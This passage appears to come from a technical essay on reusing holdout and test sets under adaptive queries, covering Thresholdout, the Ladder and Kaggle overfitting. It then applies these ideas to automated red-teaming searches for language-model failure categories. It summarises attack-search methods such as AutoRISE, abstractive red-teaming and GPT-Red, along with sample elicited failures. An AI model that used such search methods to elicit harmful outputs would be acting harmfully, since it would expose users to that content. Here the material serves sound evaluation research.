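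With this protection, an honest analyst would get less accurate scores for the 1,000 guessers than with exact averages. The advantage of noise also shrinks as the required accuracy rises. If every answer must be within 10 points, the formulas allow about 100 adaptive queries on 10,000 items with exact averages and about 10,000 with noise, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At 5 points, the numbers fall to about 25 and 625.

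Fewer items can suffice if the analyst adapts only a few times. Suppose the queries come in r batches, and each batch depends only on the answers to earlier batches. The majority-vote attack, for example, has only two batches, the guessers and the vote. Dwork and colleagues give a method that needs about r log k/α² items, even if the batch boundaries aren't specified. The method answers queries from one part of the data until a check against a holdout detects overfitting, then moves on to a fresh part, so it uses up data only when adaptivity has caused overfitting.

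### Limits near n² queries

With a fixed tolerance, the noise method answers about n² adaptive queries from n items. Hardt and Ullman proved the first limit on efficient methods, showing that no computationally efficient mechanism can accurately answer somewhat more than n³ adaptive queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to order n², which matches the noise method apart from logarithmic factors.

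Both proofs construct an analyst who knows the distribution D but not which items are in the sample. The analyst works out the sample from the answers and then asks a query on which the sample is unrepresentative. To work out the sample, the analyst uses a *fingerprinting code*, which cryptographers invented to catch people who copy films or software. The seller marks each customer's copy differently, so that a pirated copy can be traced even if several customers spliced theirs together. In the proofs, the sampled items correspond to the customers, and the mechanism's answers correspond to the pirated copy. Accurate answers have to reflect the marks on the sampled items, so over many queries the analyst can identify those items.

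Hardt and Ullman recover one item at a time, with roughly n² queries for each, or n³ in total. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive code that stops sending marks to an item once it has traced that item, and they recover nearly all the items within order n² queries.

These results assume that *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it. The analyst needs them to encrypt each query so that the mechanism can read only the values for items in its sample. Otherwise, the mechanism could protect itself by examining how the query treats other items. The encryption works only against mechanisms with limited computing power.

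The data must also have enough dimensions. If d yes-or-no attributes describe each item, there are 2^d possible items, and this number has to grow faster than any fixed power of n. Otherwise a large sample contains nearly every possible item in about the right proportion, so any query gives about the same answer on the sample as on the population. With ten attributes, for example, there are only 1,024 possible items.

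The limit needs no cryptographic assumption when the data have far more dimensions. Steinke and Ullman show that when each of the n items has on the order of n² dimensions, even a mechanism with unlimited computing power fails after on the order of n² queries. Hardt and Ullman, whose version needs about n³ dimensions, cite genetic studies as a real example of data with many more dimensions than items, since a study may have hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome.

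Between these extremes, a slow mechanism can answer many more queries than an efficient one. If d is small compared with n², the number it can answer grows exponentially with n/√d. However, its running time grows with the number of possible items, which is about 10³⁰ for items with just 100 yes-or-no attributes.

Answering more than about n² queries is hard even when the analyst doesn't know the true distribution in advance. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) describes later work by Nissim and others that shows this by having a separate party choose the distribution. This bears on whether the limit matters in practice, because an analyst who already knows the distribution has little need to ask about it. However, *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (2026) points out that the hardness results assume a mechanism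 that must work for every possible distribution. A mechanism for a narrower class of data might therefore need fewer items.

Correlated data, another departure from the standard model, weakens the guarantees further. Cohen and colleagues cite a result that, under natural conditions, even a randomised mechanism can answer only about n queries on such data. Test items are often correlated, for instance when a writer produces many variations on one template, so the number of items can overstate how much a test set can be reused.

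Cohen and colleagues also proved, with help from ChatGPT, that the noise is necessary. Any mechanism without randomness fails after about n log n queries against an analyst with unlimited computing power. In the simplest case, the analyst lists every sample the mechanism might hold and works out how the mechanism would answer each query with each sample. The analyst then picks a query for which any accurate answer rules out at least a tenth of the remaining samples, and repeats this until only the true sample is left. Against an analyst with ordinary computing power, a mechanism can instead use pseudorandom numbers generated from the sample itself, again under the usual cryptographic assumptions.

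### Thresholdout

A researcher with a training set and a holdout often needs the holdout only to check whether a result on the training set is real, not to give a precise answer. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* to design *Thresholdout*, an algorithm through which the researcher queries the holdout.

Thresholdout takes five inputs: a training set, which the researcher can examine freely; a holdout, which the researcher can't see; a threshold T, such as 0.04; a noise level σ; and a budget B, the number of times the algorithm may use the holdout to correct an estimate from the training set. It draws all its noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and in which large values are exponentially rare.

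1. Add noise of scale 2σ to T to get a working threshold.
2. When a query φ arrives, check the budget. If it has run out, refuse to answer.
3. Otherwise, compute the average of φ on the training set and on the holdout.
4. Draw fresh noise of scale 4σ and add it to the working threshold for this one comparison.
5. If the two averages differ by no more than this amount, return the training average. The budget stays the same.
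6. If they differ by more, return the holdout average with noise of scale σ added. Reduce the budget by one and draw a new working threshold.

For example, suppose a classifier has 52% accuracy on the training set and 51% on the holdout. With a threshold of 4 points, Thresholdout will normally return 52%. The researcher already knew that figure, and learns only that the holdout accuracy is close to it. If the classifier scored 64% on the training set and 51% on the holdout, Thresholdout would return a figure close to 51% and use up one unit of the budget.

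Most of the information about the holdout gets out in step 6, so the cost depends mainly on how often the researcher overfits the training set. The theorem covers m queries, a tolerance τ and a risk β. It says that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth as long as fewer than B queries so far have had a training average that is wrong by more than τ/2. The holdout must have a size of order

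(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The first factor is the holdout size needed to answer m queries fixed in advance, and the second is how many times larger the holdout must be to allow for the corrections. The number of queries can therefore be exponential in n, as long as the number of corrections stays somewhat below n².

The constants hidden in "of order" are very large. For 1,000 queries, a tolerance of 10 points, a 5% risk and a budget of ten, the full formula in the paper gives a holdout of about 17 million items, whereas 1,000 queries fixed in advance would need about 530. The theorem describes how the required holdout size grows, but the sizes it gives are too large to be practical for a real test set. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not intended for direct application, and they used more relaxed ones in their experiments.

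Their main experiment simulated a researcher analyzing data in which no attribute predicted the label. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 items, each item had 10,000 attributes drawn from a normal distribution, and the labels were random. The researcher kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label was at least one standard deviation from zero in both sets, with the same sign. About 5% of the attributes, or 500, would pass this test by chance. The researcher then took the kept attributes with the strongest correlations in the training set and predicted the label by a vote among them.

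With 500 attributes, the classifier averaged over 63% accuracy on both the training set and the ordinary holdout across 100 repetitions, with a standard deviation below half a percentage point. Its true accuracy was 50%. The holdout score didn't reveal the overfitting because the researcher had already used the holdout to choose the attributes.

Dwork and colleagues then ran the same procedure through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04 and Gaussian noise in place of Laplace noise. The classifier no longer overfitted the holdout. Thresholdout's reported accuracy could still be up to 4 points off, because the algorithm returns the training accuracy whenever it is within the threshold of the holdout accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak real connection with the label, and the researcher still found a good classifier. This matters because a mechanism could also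 prevent every false discovery by revealing nothing.

The experiments show that looser settings can protect against one natural way of overfitting, but not that they would stop a researcher who was trying to defeat them. The theorem covers that case, under much more demanding requirements.

### Releasing only a pass or a fail

A holdout can support many more adaptive checks if it reveals less each time. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes a holdout that reports only whether a hypothesis passed, without a score or p-value. A scientist can then test exponentially many false hypotheses, as long as the search stops once a few have passed.

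They explain this with a thought experiment in which a scientist never consults the holdout, assumes each hypothesis has failed, and moves on to the next. The resulting list of hypotheses doesn't depend on the holdout, so the ordinary union bound applies to it. A scientist who does consult the holdout but gets only "fail" results produces the same list. The holdout's answers can't change the search until a hypothesis passes.

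By comparison, Thresholdout uses up some of its budget each time a hypothesis overfits the training data, which will happen often in an open-ended search. However, the pass-or-fail method doesn't measure how large an effect is. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest measuring that on another small holdout, used only for the hypotheses that pass.

### The Ladder

Competitors on a leaderboard need more than a pass or a fail, but they mainly want to know whether they have beaten their previous best. Blum and Hardt designed the *Ladder* to tell them little more than this. It keeps the best error rate so far as the record and uses a fixed step size η. When a submission arrives, the Ladder computes its error rate on the hidden items. If that rate is more than η below the record, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new record. Otherwise it shows the old record again.

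Suppose the record is 30% and the step is 1 point. Submissions with error rates of 29.6% and 45% both get the reply "30%", while one with an error rate of 28.7% gets "29%".

The majority-vote attack depends on small differences between scores, and the Ladder hides nearly all of them. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the record can fall by a step of η only about 1/η times, or about 100 times for a step of 1 percentage point, regardless of the number of submissions. A list of which submissions set a record, and what each new record was, describes everything the Ladder has published, since every other reply repeats the one before. For k submissions, this list takes about (1/η) log(k/η) bits.

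The short description makes the union bound useful again. An analyst's next submission depends only on the replies so far, so there are at most as many possible submissions as possible descriptions. The logarithm of the number of descriptions is about (1/η) log(k/η), whereas with exact scores it would be proportional to k. A smaller step η makes the record more precise but allows more descriptions. The best choice of η gives an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which again depends on the number of submissions k only through its logarithm.

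In exchange, the Ladder has a weaker guarantee. It bounds the *leaderboard error*, which is the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the published record and the true error rate of the best submission so far. It gives no accurate score for a submission that doesn't set a record. This is how Blum and Hardt avoid the n² limit, which applies to mechanisms that answer every query.

The guarantee is loose for test sets of ordinary size. With 10,000 items, 1,000 submissions and a 5% risk, the bound in the proof is about 16 points even with the best step size. This is larger than the false gain from the majority-vote attack. However, the bound rises only to about 19 points for a million submissions, while a bound proportional to √(k/n) would be too large to be informative.

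Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below order √(log k/n), even for submissions fixed in advance. The error bound they proved for the Ladder is larger than this limit.

A version for practical use sets its own step size. It publishes a new record only if a submission improves on the previous best by more than the standard error of the difference between the two. This rule is a heuristic because the usual significance test assumes that submissions don't depend on the hidden items, whereas adaptive submissions may depend on them.

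They tested this version on 4,000 random labels with the majority-vote attack, adapted to use only the submissions that had set a record. Under Kaggle's method, the reported error rate fell well below the true 50%. Under the Ladder, it stayed within the range they would expect from the luckiest of k random guesses. Each new record is harder to beat, so records among random guesses soon become rare, and the attacker has only about log k useful submissions to combine.

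They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's method, and the few changes among the top ten were not statistically significant. That competition had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder doesn't distort a leaderboard that is already reliable. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the simulated attack.

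The protection weakens if one person can open many accounts, each with its own record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that keeping the error below ε with M accounts then takes about M/ε³ items, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the data needed grows in proportion to M. Blum and Hardt suggest keeping one record for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, a method that doesn't rely on competitors being honest about their accounts.

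Researchers may sometimes follow the Ladder's rule without knowing it. Someone who looks at a holdout only to see whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best learns about as much as the Ladder would reveal. Blum and Hardt offer this as one reason heavy reuse of a holdout sometimes does little damage in practice.

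## Applying the query bounds to a search over prompts

In the holdout theorems, an analyst tries one model after another on a fixed set of test items. In a search for failures, the model stays fixed and the searcher tries one kind of prompt after another. The theorems still apply if we swap the roles.

| | Reusing a test set | Searching for failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The test items | The source model |
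| Varied | The model | The kind of prompt |
| Query | How often is this model right? | How often does the model fail on prompts of kind c? |
| Sample | The test items | The prompts and responses drawn so far |
| Usual error | A model looks better than it is | A kind of prompt looks worse than it is |

In this version, each item in the sample consists of a prompt x from the input distribution D and the model's response y. The claim "this model fails on prompts of kind c" becomes a statistical query that equals 1 if x is of kind c and y is a failure, and 0 otherwise. Its average over the population is s × f, where s is the share of prompts of kind c and f is the failure rate on those prompts.

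To get the failure rate f for one kind of prompt, the evaluator has to divide the query's answer by s, that kind's share of D, which magnifies any error in the answer. If the kind makes up 1% of D, an answer that is off by one percentage point, excellent by the theorems' standards, can make the estimated failure rate off by 100 points. Evaluators who care about narrow categories therefore do better to draw a separate sample within each one.

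### The worst of 1,000 categories

Suppose an evaluator does this for 1,000 categories of prompt, with 50 trials in each. The model truly fails 2% of the time in every category, so there is nothing to find. On average a category shows one failure, but the counts vary:

| Failures in 50 trials | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of categories | 364 | 372 | 186 | 61 | 15 | 3 |

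The category with the most failures has exactly five in 58% of such searches, and six or more in another 38%. The evaluator would typically report a 10% failure rate for that category, five times the true rate.

The union bound guards against this but requires a strict threshold. To keep the risk of any false alarm below 5%, the evaluator would have to ignore every category with fewer than eight failures. A category with a true failure rate of 10% would reach that threshold only about one time in eight, so the evaluator would miss most of the weaknesses worth finding.

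A looser threshold lets in more false alarms. If ten of the 1,000 categories truly fail 10% of the time and the rest fail 2% of the time, a threshold of five failures catches about six of the ten and about three of the other 990, so about a third of the evaluator's list is false alarms. The real finds also have an average measured failure rate of 13%, higher than their true rate of 10%.

### What adaptive choice adds

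So far the evaluator has fixed the categories in advance. Choosing each category based on earlier results adds no further overfitting if every new category gets its own new prompts and responses, because the earlier results can't affect how the model will do on prompts that nobody has drawn yet. The union bound then still needs to cover only the categories tried.

Overfitting becomes a risk when the evaluator reuses old transcripts. Suppose each prompt has 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as being in Russian or asking for a list. The evaluator finds the attribute with the highest failure rate, then the best second attribute to add to it, and so on up to four. This takes only 154 comparisons, but the search could have ended at any of about 102,000 combinations, and the union bound has to cover them all. The data required grows with the logarithm of the number of combinations, so the evaluator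 needs only about 1.7 times as much as for 154 comparisons fixed in advance. But if the categories are free text, descriptions of 50 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can take 10¹⁵⁰ forms, and the evaluator would need about 40 times as much data as for the fixed comparisons.

Nakkiran and Błasiok give an extreme example of fitting a claim to data already seen. A researcher meets 20 random people, writes down their names, and proposes that at least 99% of people have a name on the list. The equivalent in a search for failing prompts is a category defined so narrowly that it covers the prompts that failed and little else. Nakkiran and Błasiok add that an honest but careless researcher can make a similar mistake by combining many weak attributes, each in the direction the data favoured, much as the majority-vote attack combines guessers.

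Searches also use early results to decide where to run further trials. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes an agent that rewrote its own red-teaming strategy over 30 cycles against GPT-4.1. One type of prompt succeeded in 6 out of 6 attempts, so the agent used it more, and it then succeeded in 4 out of 13. In its log, the agent attributed the first result to "small-sample luck". The second sample is also small, so it is compatible with true rates from 9% to 61%.

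In this case the search corrected itself, because it runs more trials on types of prompt that look promising. But if a type does badly at first through bad luck, the search drops it and its low score is never corrected. A table of rates from an adaptive search can therefore overstate some rates and understate others, and the understated rates are harder to notice.

### Confirming on fresh prompts

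The repair is to separate finding from measuring:

1. Stop the search and write down the surviving categories, the method for drawing prompts from each, and the answer key.
2. Draw new prompts from each category and collect new responses.
3. Report the failure rate on the new trials alone.

The frozen categories don't depend on the new data, so the bound for queries fixed in advance applies again, and it only has to cover the categories that survived. In the example with ten real weaknesses, about nine categories survive. Giving each one 200 fresh trials takes 1,800 trials, less than 4% of the 50,000 used in the search. A category with a true failure rate of 2% would show about four failures, and one with a true rate of 10% would show about 20. Requiring at least 11 failures would keep the 10% category about 99% of the time and the 2% category less than 0.3% of the time.

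The prompts have to be new as well as the responses, because the search may have drawn unusually hard examples of the category, and rerunning the same prompts would keep those examples. If the evaluator rewords a category after seeing the fresh results, testing the new version requires another set of new prompts and responses.

One language model can easily write fresh prompts and another can grade the responses, but an evaluator may still not have enough prompts to test for rare failures. If a model passes n independent trials without a failure, the evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. Ruling out a 1% failure rate therefore takes about 300 prompts, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates, for a given standard of evidence, the harm rate above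 which a benchmark of modest size can certify a category as safe. Above that rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. No passive benchmark of feasible size can certify safety below it. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Expert grading also makes fresh data scarce. If a specialist needs five minutes per response, grading the 1,800 trials above would take 150 hours. Real user conversations are scarce in narrow categories. A category that makes up one in 10,000 conversations appears about ten times in a log of 100,000. The evaluator can generate more prompts of the same kind, but the result then applies to the generated prompts, which may differ from what users write.

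An evaluator can make a scarce holdout last longer by using it only for pass-or-fail verdicts, as in the method of Nakkiran and Błasiok. They prove that if a researcher tests up to s claims, stops after k pass, and uses tests that each have a false-positive risk of at most p, the risk of accepting any false claim is at most sᵏ × p. For many standard tests, the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so testing up to 1,000 categories and stopping at the third confirmed weakness would take about 2.4 times as much data as stopping at the first. Nakkiran and Błasiok also suggest that a journal could keep the holdout private and return only the verdicts. A third party could do the same for a set of expert-graded conversations.

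### Abstractive red-teaming

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of this kind over categories written in plain language, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." The aim was to find failures that ordinary users would run into. Fixed sets of prompts are too small to catch rare failures, and methods that optimise a single prompt tend to find wording that no user would type.

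They trained one model to write categories and another to write realistic queries within a category, using 1.4 million queries from public datasets. A third model scored how badly each response violated one of 12 principles, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." They then compared two search methods with random sampling. The first, category-level reinforcement learning, trains the category writer to propose categories that score highly. The second, query-category iteration, keeps the five highest-scoring queries and has a language model describe what they have in common. It then tries new queries from that description and from looser versions of it, and repeats the process.

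A category's score was the average over 16 queries. Each run could send 102,400 queries to the target model, enough to score 6,400 categories. The comparison uses the best category found. For the principle against advocating AI supremacy, the best category for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 2.9 under random sampling, 11.7 under reinforcement learning and 10.9 under query-category iteration.

Each score comes from the same 16 queries used to select the winning category, and the paper doesn't describe rescoring the winners on new queries. The scores are therefore probably too high, though the ranking of the methods looks safe. Random sampling also selected the highest-scoring of about 6,400 categories, while query-category iteration scores only about 400 because it spends most of its queries on exploring. Selection should therefore have inflated the random-sampling baseline more, yet it still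 scored much lower.

An appendix comes close to properly confirming the search's findings for a few categories. In one category, the user asks in Russian for a set number of disadvantages of Paris, based on tourists' experiences. The search had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to complain about migrants in reply. Rahn and colleagues drew a new query from the category for each trial and used a different judge, GPT-4.1 mini, to classify whether the response presented migrants as a problem. The judge classified 29% of responses as doing so. Using a different judge matters because a search can also exploit the scoring model's mistakes, which fresh queries alone would not reveal.

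The complaint appears in 29% of exchanges, which is a high rate for such an ordinary request, so the finding is real. It is weaker than the claim in the March 2026 summary by Rahn and colleagues that a new query in a category "will trigger similar behavior". The paper prints three sample exchanges from this category, and all three contain the complaint. Three random exchanges would all contain it only about one time in 40, so the printed samples are best read as illustrations.

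Further tests on fresh queries showed that the finding was narrow. Replacing any one attribute, for example Russian with Ukrainian or Paris with Rome, lowered the rate in every case the researchers tried. For a category that led Claude Opus 4.1 to suggest crimes as business ideas, they removed attributes in stages, taking 500 samples at each stage, and the average score fell steadily. Adding attributes raises the failure rate within a category but shrinks the share of real queries that fall into it. Some categories from reinforcement learning had ten or more attributes.

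Rahn and colleagues chose these cases because the behaviour was interesting and easy to define, so the results don't give a confirmed rate for the other categories. Getting one would take two hundred fresh queries per category, about 0.2% of the budget for a single run.

### Selecting prompts and programs on reused items

Developers tune a prompt by trying many versions on a small set of items and keeping the one with the highest score. A failure search instead keeps the category with the lowest score, but in both cases the selected score is partly due to luck.

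In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed selection set. They also scored the instructions on 600 held-out items.

For a single round on fresh items, they give a formula for how much the best candidate's measured gain overstates its true gain, on average:

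(1 − h) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains, h is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, where K is the number of candidates. κ is 1.03 for four candidates and 3.24 for 1,000.

In the example of 1,000 identical categories, h is zero and σ is 2 percentage points, so the formula predicts an overstatement of 6.4 points and a worst category at 8.4%. The exact average for the worst category is 10.8%. The formula assumes a normal distribution, but counts of rare failures have a longer upper tail, so the predicted overstatement will tend to be too low in searches for rare misbehaviour.

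In a pre-registered experiment with four combinations of model and task, the final score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Hu and Tang found similar gaps with GEPA, an established prompt optimiser that rewrites instructions after reflecting on failures, and in loops that started from an already good instruction. The table gives results with 16 selection items on three tasks: TREC (classifying questions), Banking77 (classifying bank customers' requests) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

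| System and task | Gain on the selection set | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Loop from a good start, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Loop from a good start, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

The overstatement stayed bounded as the loops reused their items. An instruction that had won partly by luck was harder to beat, so the gains from later replacements were overstated by less than the formula predicts for fresh items. But a lucky winner can also block a better candidate. A failure search that keeps only the worst category found so far can likewise miss one that is truly worse.

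A small selection set did not always lead to a worse result. GEPA's held-out gains were about the same with 16 items as with 256, because scoring each candidate on fewer items let it try many more candidates. In the self-rewriting loops, larger selection sets brought larger real gains on TREC but not on GSM8K. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, including one that confirmed each winner on the other half of the selection set, did not beat keeping whatever scored best. If this carries over to failure searches, evaluators can search with few trials per category, provided they afterwards take separate measurements of what they find.

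Hu and Tang tested such a measurement. They scored the first and the latest instruction on 64 unused items, which took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as a loop with 16 items uses to score candidates. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that resolving gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

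When fresh items are too scarce for a single split, an evaluator can split them repeatedly. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SIREN, which starts after a tuner has finished and the developer has frozen a shortlist of prompts or programs. SIREN randomly divides a pool of items that the tuner never used into two halves. It gives more weight to candidates that score better on the first half, then uses those weights to average the candidates' scores on the second half. It repeats this over ten splits and averages the results. It computes confidence intervals by randomly reweighting the items, which accounts for their influence on both the candidate weights and the final scores.

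They tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Combining the two subjects with 11 open-weight models, two tuners and four tuning budgets gave 176 cases. The winner's score on the whole pool, which is commonly reported, exceeded their reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and tuner. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. SIREN matched the reference on whether tuning had improved on the default prompt in 167 of the 176 cases, compared with 109 for the winner's score.

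Most of this difference comes from the reference value rather than luck. The reference value describes SIREN's own weighted mixture of candidates, and the weights in these experiments were almost equal. For example, if two candidates have 35% and 30% accuracy, the better one gets a weight of only 51%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, which the best candidate should beat. When Xu and colleagues compared each method's estimate with the fresh-data performance of the rule it describes, the average errors were 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both got the direction right in 165 cases.

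Reporting the winner's score did little harm here because the tuner had not used the evaluation pool. In their simulations, the winner's score became more optimistic as more candidates were scored on the same data. Applied to a failure search, SIREN would estimate the failure rate for a rule such as "pick the categories that look worst", averaged over splits, rather than the rate for any one category. Its guarantee also applies only once the shortlist is frozen, and Xu and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work.

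### A sample of one model

All of these bounds and repairs concern new items for the same model. Every response in the sample comes from the source model, so the sample represents only that model's responses. A claim about other models needs a sample of models, but a suite built by probing one model samples only that model.

More prompts can't make up for this. Suppose categories fail 2% of the time on average, and the evaluator finds one that fails 12% of the time on the source model and confirms it on fresh prompts. Suppose also that half of the variance between categories comes from shared difficulty and half from model-specific weakness. The best guess for a second model is then 7%, since only half of the ten-point excess should carry over. Testing the source model on ten thousand more prompts would make the 12% estimate very precise, but estimating the proportion that carries over requires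 data from other models.

The proportion can be low. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated attacker trained through self-play, tested attacks from an early training run on different models and found that they did "not always transfer well", which it attributes to the attacker finding strategies specific to each model. Rahn and colleagues ran a separate search for each target model, so the 29% for the Paris category applies only to Claude 3.5 Haiku. A result also may not hold for a later version of the source model, because retraining can change its responses to any of the prompts.

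## Whether repeated use of a test set has caused overfitting

The theorems on reusable holdouts describe how much an analyst could overfit in the worst case, but we can also check how much overfitting has occurred in practice. Researchers tuned image classifiers against the same test sets for almost a decade, and competitors have submitted tens of thousands of models to a single leaderboard. Most cases showed little overfitting. The main exceptions involve small test sets, feedback on many criteria at once, and developers who could see the test items.

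### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as birds and trucks. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set for it. If published accuracies came partly from fitting the old test images, the same classifiers should be less accurate on the new ones.

The team took about 2,000 new images from the same collection as the original images. They matched the mix of subjects within each class, such as the large share of stealth bombers among the aeroplanes. One author chose images by following the original instructions, and another checked them. They ran no classifier until the set was finished, so no model's answers could influence the selection. All 30 classifiers did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell from about 93% to 85% for two widely used types of classifier,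 and from 97% to 93% for the best classifier.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise for ImageNet, a much larger benchmark with 1,000 classes. They collected 10,000 new images from Flickr and paid online workers to check them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 with a wider range of classifiers. For the best ImageNet model, the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

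They divided each drop into three parts:

old accuracy − new accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is how much reuse has raised the old score above the model's accuracy on the population the old test set was drawn from. The distribution gap is the difference between the model's accuracy on that population and its accuracy on the population the new images were drawn from. Sampling error comes from chance in which new images the team drew, and with 10,000 images it is only about one percentage point.

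Results for many models can help separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, which results for one model can't do. Later classifiers followed more rounds of tuning on the same images, so they should have lost more accuracy if reuse caused the drop, but they lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 images went with 1.7 extra points on the new ones, and on ImageNet the figure was 1.1. The models' rankings hardly changed between the old and new images.

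A harder test spreads out scores that were bunched near 100%, so a slope above 1 does not mean that newer classifiers were more robust. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, both on a normal scale. On that scale, the best CIFAR-10 classifier (98.4% to 95.5%) and one of the weakest (85.6% to 73.1%) drop by the same amount, about 0.45 units, so reuse did not add to the newer, better classifier's drop. This comparison is fairly sensitive. If reuse had inflated the best classifier's old score by one point, the model would predict a score of about 93% on the new images, which is below the 95% confidence interval for the classifier's actual score.

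The evidence for a distribution gap comes from how the team chose the ImageNet images. They recorded the share of workers who picked each image as an example of its class, then built three test sets from the same pool.

| Rule for choosing images | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in accuracy from the old test set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old images' shares | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
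| At least 70% of workers | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The most often picked | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled images, but changing the rule for selecting them changed accuracy by 14 points, more than the average drop. A small difference in selection could therefore have caused the drop, although this doesn't identify what made the matched set harder than the original. Recht and colleagues also could not rule out that reusing the original test set had raised every old score by a similar amount, which would leave the rankings unchanged.

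### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Most Kaggle competitions avoid a distribution gap because Kaggle splits one test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the competition, but the private scores, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. The difference between a submission's two scores therefore directly estimates its adaptivity gap.

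Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Thirty-four of these used plain accuracy, and the most popular had 35,247 submissions. In nearly all of the 34, public and private accuracy rose together. The researchers expected the most overfitting in the top 10% of submissions by public score. In the four most popular competitions, the two scores for this group differed by at most about one point, and in one of them the private score was higher.

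Mild overfitting probably occurred. Most of these popular competitions had more large differences than a random split would produce. The excess was greatest among the top submissions and smallest among teams' first submissions, as one would expect if teams were gradually fitting the public items. However, with hundreds of thousands of test items, even a tiny difference is statistically significant.

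Of the five competitions with a large average difference, one had a non-random split, three had very few items in one part of the test set (90, 100 and 209), and one had about 4,000 items from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat these as outliers rather than examples of adaptive overfitting, partly because the difference shrank among the best submissions. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set. A developer's 200-item suite is more like these outliers than the other competitions.

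Individual teams can still overfit badly. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes Kaggle's Higgs boson competition, which had nearly 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though with considerable variation. Kaggle limits how often teams can submit, as Blum and Hardt point out, so these results are weak evidence of what would happen with unlimited feedback.

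### Similar models and many classes

One explanation for the mild overfitting is that the models people submit make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. When models fail on the same images, a particular test set tends to raise or lower their scores together, so picking the highest scorer inflates the result less. On a test set of 10,000 items, the scores of two equally accurate models would typically differ by chance by 0.6 percentage points at 62% agreement and 0.4 points at 85%.

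Taking similarity between models into account strengthens the guarantee only slightly. For models fixed in advance, the usual union bound already allows about 257,000 models to be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with every score within one point of the truth. Similarity raises that number about fourfold, but because the error bound depends on the logarithm of the number of models, this is equivalent to reducing the error by roughly 4%. Mania and colleagues prove a larger benefit for adaptive queries, but only if a small set of models resembles everything the analyst might have submitted, and their measurements cover only the non-adaptive case. They see similarity as one of several explanations that work together.

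Similarity between language models limits overfitting less than it first appears to. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) study developers who privately test several versions of a model and publish the best score. They cite Meta, which tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before a release. Under their assumptions, 27 related versions give a developer as much chance of a lucky high score as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how closely the related versions' scores are correlated.

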